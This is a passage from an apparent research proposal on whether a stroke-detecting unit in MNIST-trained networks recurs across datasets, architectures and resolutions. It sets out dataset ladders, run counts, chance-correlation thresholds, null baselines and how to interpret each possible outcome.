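The experiment changes the random start first because the result is the baseline for later comparisons. If a role recurs in only 60 per cent of retrained digit networks, finding it in 60 per cent of clothing networks would mean that changing the dataset had not made it less common. Guth and Ménard applied the same reasoning to photographs. They retrained an ImageNet network from a new random start and treated the similarity between the two runs as the most they could expect between networks trained on different datasets. They also shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, so that every network could have the same layers.

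The datasets could run as follows:

| Training images | Main change from the row above |
|---|---|
| MNIST | |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | Different characters, still drawn in light strokes on black |
| Fashion-MNIST | Filled shapes replace strokes |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels | Photographs fill the frame, and either side of an edge may be brighter |
| CIFAR-10 in colour, at the same size | Colour |
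| ImageNet in colour, at the same size | Many more classes and more varied images |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels | Resolution |

The first five datasets all have ten classes, which matters because Guth and Ménard found that networks relied on more weight patterns when trained on datasets with more classes or more variety. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the experimenter should also use 50,000 from each of the first three datasets.

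The step from clothing to grey photographs still changes several things at once. Two extra datasets would help separate them. One would contain MNIST digits pasted onto patches of photographs, which removes the blank background but keeps the strokes. The other would contain the outlines of CIFAR objects drawn in white on black, which puts the shapes of photographed objects on a blank background.

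Full-size ImageNet also needs a larger network. The experimenter should train that larger network on MNIST too, and check that the unit's role still appears before changing the images.

#### How many runs

Each combination needs several training runs. A role that forms in half of all runs will appear in five out of five only about 3 per cent of the time, so five successes are good evidence that the role forms more often than not.

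Showing that a role is absent takes more runs. A role that forms in 45 per cent of networks would be missing from all five runs about 5 per cent of the time, so failing to find a role in five runs can't rule out that it is fairly common. With ten runs, a role that forms in about 26 per cent of networks would have the same chance of being missed.

Changing one factor at a time also can't show whether two factors interact. For example, stroke detectors might reappear in convolutional networks trained on photographs but not in transformers trained on them. To find out, the experimenter would have to train every architecture on every dataset. Four architectures, the six small datasets in the table and ten runs of each combination would require 240 small networks. This is practical, since the 2020 study used only one computer with a single graphics card.

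### Step 3: search the units, then the directions

The experimenter would show each new network the same drawings and correlate every unit's responses with those of the original digit unit. The search should cover all layers, because a deeper network may form the detector at a different depth. A candidate would count as a match only if its preferred orientation and curvature are close to the original's and ablating it has a similar effect.

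The search should start with units because a more flexible method can find similarity almost anywhere. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision models from families such as convolutional networks and transformers. They tested how well different measures of similarity could tell the families apart, using

```
d′ = (average similarity within a family − average similarity between families)
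     / typical spread of the similarities
```

Of the three mappings, the strictest, which matches units to units, was best at detecting differences, with a d′ of 3.59. Allowing a rotation reduced d′ to 3.18, and allowing any weighted sums reduced it to 2.33. However, a measure that ignores units and compares only which images a model represents as similar scored higher, at 3.95. The study used layers near the output, so it supports a strict search in general but does not show which measure would work best for stroke detectors.

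If no unit qualifies, the experimenter would look for a direction. The simplest way is to find the weighted sum of a layer's units that best predicts the original unit's responses to half of the drawings, then test it on the other half. A sparse autoencoder could also be used to find candidate directions without using the drawings, though the experimenter would have to train it several times to check that the directions are stable.

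A direction needs an ablation too. Let h be the layer's list of activations, d the direction (scaled to length 1), and m the average reading along it. The experimenter replaces h with

```
h′ = h − (h · d − m) d
```

This sets the reading along d to its average and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. For a single unit, this means fixing the unit at its average activation.

The experimenter should choose the measure and the passing threshold in advance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that whether networks seem to converge on the same representations depends crucially on the measure. An experimenter who could try several measures and adjust the threshold afterwards could easily find a combination under which the role recurs.

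### Confounds

#### Resolution and stroke width

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect it. In the 2020 design, it is 5 pixels wide in the first layer, 14 in the second and 32 in the third, so a third-layer unit can receive an entire digit. An MNIST stroke is about three pixels wide. Enlarging the digit from 28 to 224 pixels makes the stroke about 24 pixels wide. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers only 11 pixels, so it would receive one side of the stroke and respond to it as an edge.

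Shapes of the wrong size can hide a unit's tuning. Pospisil and colleagues used shapes 32 pixels wide, which were larger than the first layer's receptive fields, and for that reason alone their curvature model fit the first-layer units poorly.

The opposite problem affects Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They showed a VGG-16 network small patches containing either a two-coloured edge or random noise, and recorded how well the best unit in each layer could tell them apart:

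| Layer | Width of receptive field (pixels) | Accuracy of the best unit, by edge angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56% |
| 2 | 5 | 60 to 63% |
| 3 | 9 | 87 to 98% |
| 4 | 11 | 82 to 97% |
| 5 | 15 | 81 to 93% |

Accuracy falls after the third layer. The later units may detect edges less well, but the patches also fill less of those units' receptive fields, and Le and Kayal warn that the test is less meaningful in higher layers.

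Scaling the drawings to each layer's receptive field would fix this. A three-pixel stroke takes up about a fifth of a 14-pixel field, so the equivalent stroke for a 70-pixel field is 15 pixels wide. Several sizes are still worth trying, because a unit may not use its whole receptive field. Guth and Ménard noticed that networks trained on smaller images used a slightly smaller part of their filters.

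#### Black backgrounds

Testolin and colleagues suspected that MNIST's black background had pushed their digit network's weights towards negative values. A stroke detector with such weights may not activate on a photograph.

The drawings should include white strokes on black, black strokes on white, strokes on textured backgrounds, and plain edges, because a photograph network might have the role for only one kind of contrast. Pospisil and colleagues showed only white shapes on black, and assumed that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects.

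Swapping the bright and dark sides of an edge turns a single first-layer unit's response into suppression, so the unit can't detect edges independently of contrast. Le and Kayal show that a second layer can do this by combining several first-layer units. Even whole networks can depend heavily on contrast and colour. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was 82.8 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs but only 32.7 per cent on their negatives.

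#### Probe images that are foreign to one network

Digit networks and photograph networks are trained on very different images. Drawn strokes are a compromise for testing both, but they resemble MNIST more than ImageNet. Pospisil and colleagues found that in AlexNet's fully connected layers, the range of responses to their shapes was only a third to a half as wide as the range for photographs. A weak response to drawn strokes therefore doesn't show that a photograph network lacks a unit with the same role.

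The experimenter can check this by looking at what activates each matched unit in its own network's images. A curve unit from a photograph network should respond to the rims of cups and wheels at the orientation expected from its responses to the drawings. If it responds to something else, such as fur, the match on drawings is misleading.

Changing the probe images would also show how much the result depends on them. When Mahner and colleagues replaced photographs of single objects with photographs of cluttered scenes, the ranking of models by how much they share stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This suggests that the ranking is fairly stable across photographs, but drawings and photographs differ much more than those two collections did.

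#### Units that hardly respond

In Pospisil and colleagues' study, 13 per cent of AlexNet's 22,096 units did not respond to any of the 362 shapes, and another 7 per cent (about 1,550 units) responded to only one. Two units that respond only to the same shape have a correlation of exactly 1. If the shapes that triggered these 1,550 units were random, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them perfectly matched a unit from another network that also responded to only one shape. The search should therefore exclude units that respond to only a few shapes, as Pospisil and colleagues did.

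### How good a match chance can produce

A search picks the best of many candidates, so some correlation will appear even if none of them has the role. Over n independent stimuli, the correlation between two unrelated units varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest of 64 random values from a bell curve is typically about 2.35 standard deviations above the average, so

```
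best chance correlation ≈ 2.35 / √n

1,000 independent stimuli:   2.35 / 31.6 ≈ 0.07
30 independent stimuli:      2.35 / 5.5  ≈ 0.4
```

A unit that responds to a stroke at 40 degrees will usually respond to one at 42 degrees too, so the drawings are not independent stimuli. Suppose there are 1,000 drawings, with 50 orientations at each of 20 curvatures. If responses change appreciably only with every fifth orientation and every seventh curvature, there are about 10 × 3 = 30 independent stimuli. Drawing the strokes at finer intervals would describe the tuning better but hardly lower the correlation expected by chance.

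Searching more units raises it further. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units, and the table shows the difference this makes:

| Candidate units | Independent stimuli | Typical best chance correlation | Correlation that chance exceeds in 5% of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.6 would thus be strong evidence in a search of 64 units with 1,000 independent stimuli, but unremarkable in a search of all of InceptionV1 with 30 stimuli. Following ten roles instead of one creates ten times as many opportunities for a chance match, so the correlation threshold should be higher still.

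Directions are even easier to match by chance than single units. A weighted sum of 64 unrelated units, fitted to 1,000 independent stimuli, explains about 64/999, or 6.4 per cent, of the variation in the target. This is a correlation of about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for the best single unit. With 30 independent stimuli there are more weights than stimuli, so a weighted sum can reproduce almost any response.

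The experimenter must therefore test directions on drawings not used in the fit. Holding out a random half of them is not enough, because a stroke at 42 degrees is almost a copy of one at 40. It would be better to hold out whole ranges, such as two of the five curvatures at every orientation.

### Null baselines

The calculation assumes that unrelated units have nothing in common, but units in two networks may respond similarly for reasons other than learning. Three baselines help measure that similarity.

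**Untrained networks** can contain units that prefer some orientations by accident, and their responses also change smoothly from one drawing to the next. The best match in an untrained network therefore reflects both this smoothness and any similarity that comes from the architecture. Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks scored near the bottom of their scale. But a simple stroke is much easier to match than a category of object, so untrained networks will probably do better in this experiment.

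Shuffling the stimuli breaks the link between the two networks' responses. Shuffling every drawing separately gives too low a baseline, because it destroys the smoothness of the responses and brings the best chance correlation back towards 0.07. Rotating all the orientations by the same random angle preserves the smoothness, but if a network has curve detectors at every orientation, the rotated responses will match a different detector. That baseline can show whether a particular orientation recurs, but it would make a complete set of curve detectors look like a chance result.

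**Random rotations** of the candidate layer's axes show, as in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, whether the match depends on individual units.

The untrained and retrained networks also provide a scale for the results:

```
recurrence = (match in new network − match in untrained network)
             / (match in retrained digit network − match in untrained network)
```

Suppose the average best correlation is 0.45 in untrained networks, 0.85 in retrained digit networks and 0.65 in clothing networks. The recurrence is then (0.65 − 0.45)/(0.85 − 0.45) = 0.5, so half of the similarity that learning produces between digit networks remains when the networks are trained on clothing instead. Without the baselines, a correlation of 0.65 would look like a much better result.

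### What the possible outcomes would show

Existing evidence suggests that a stroke role is most likely to disappear in Fashion-MNIST, where Pearce and colleagues found edge features instead. If it does, the experimenter should check whether the unit's closest match in the clothing network is an edge detector with the same orientation. Such a match would suggest that networks adapt a common oriented detector to their images, which is a weaker kind of generality than having units with the same role.

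If a role recurs only in convolutional networks, the fully connected and transformer networks might lack the feature, or they might have it only at some positions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* gives a reason to look carefully, because some units in its fully connected CIFAR network seem to respond to a kind of object wherever it appears, even though the architecture doesn't make them do so. The experimenter should therefore test each unit in those networks at many positions before concluding that the role is absent.

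| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The role does not recur in retrained digit networks | It depends on the random start, so its absence from photograph networks would say little about the images |
| It recurs in retrained digit networks but not in wider or deeper ones | It depends on the network's size, perhaps because larger networks divide the role among several units |
| It recurs equally often in untrained networks | The architecture or the test produces the match, not learning |
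| It recurs with other characters but not with clothing | It depends on images made of strokes |
| It recurs with clothing but not with grey photographs | It may depend on the blank background, which digits pasted onto photographs would test |
| It recurs with small photographs but not full-size ones | Resolution matters, or the drawings were the wrong size for the larger network |
| It recurs only as a direction | The feature is general, but the single-unit detector is not |
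| It recurs in convolutional networks only | Convolution helps the role to form, and similar images are not enough |
| The tuning recurs but the effect of ablation does not | The networks detect the same stroke but use it differently, or other units compensate for the loss |
| Tuning and effect both recur as a single unit, in every architecture and dataset | The role is general across the networks tested, which would be strong evidence for universality in this case |
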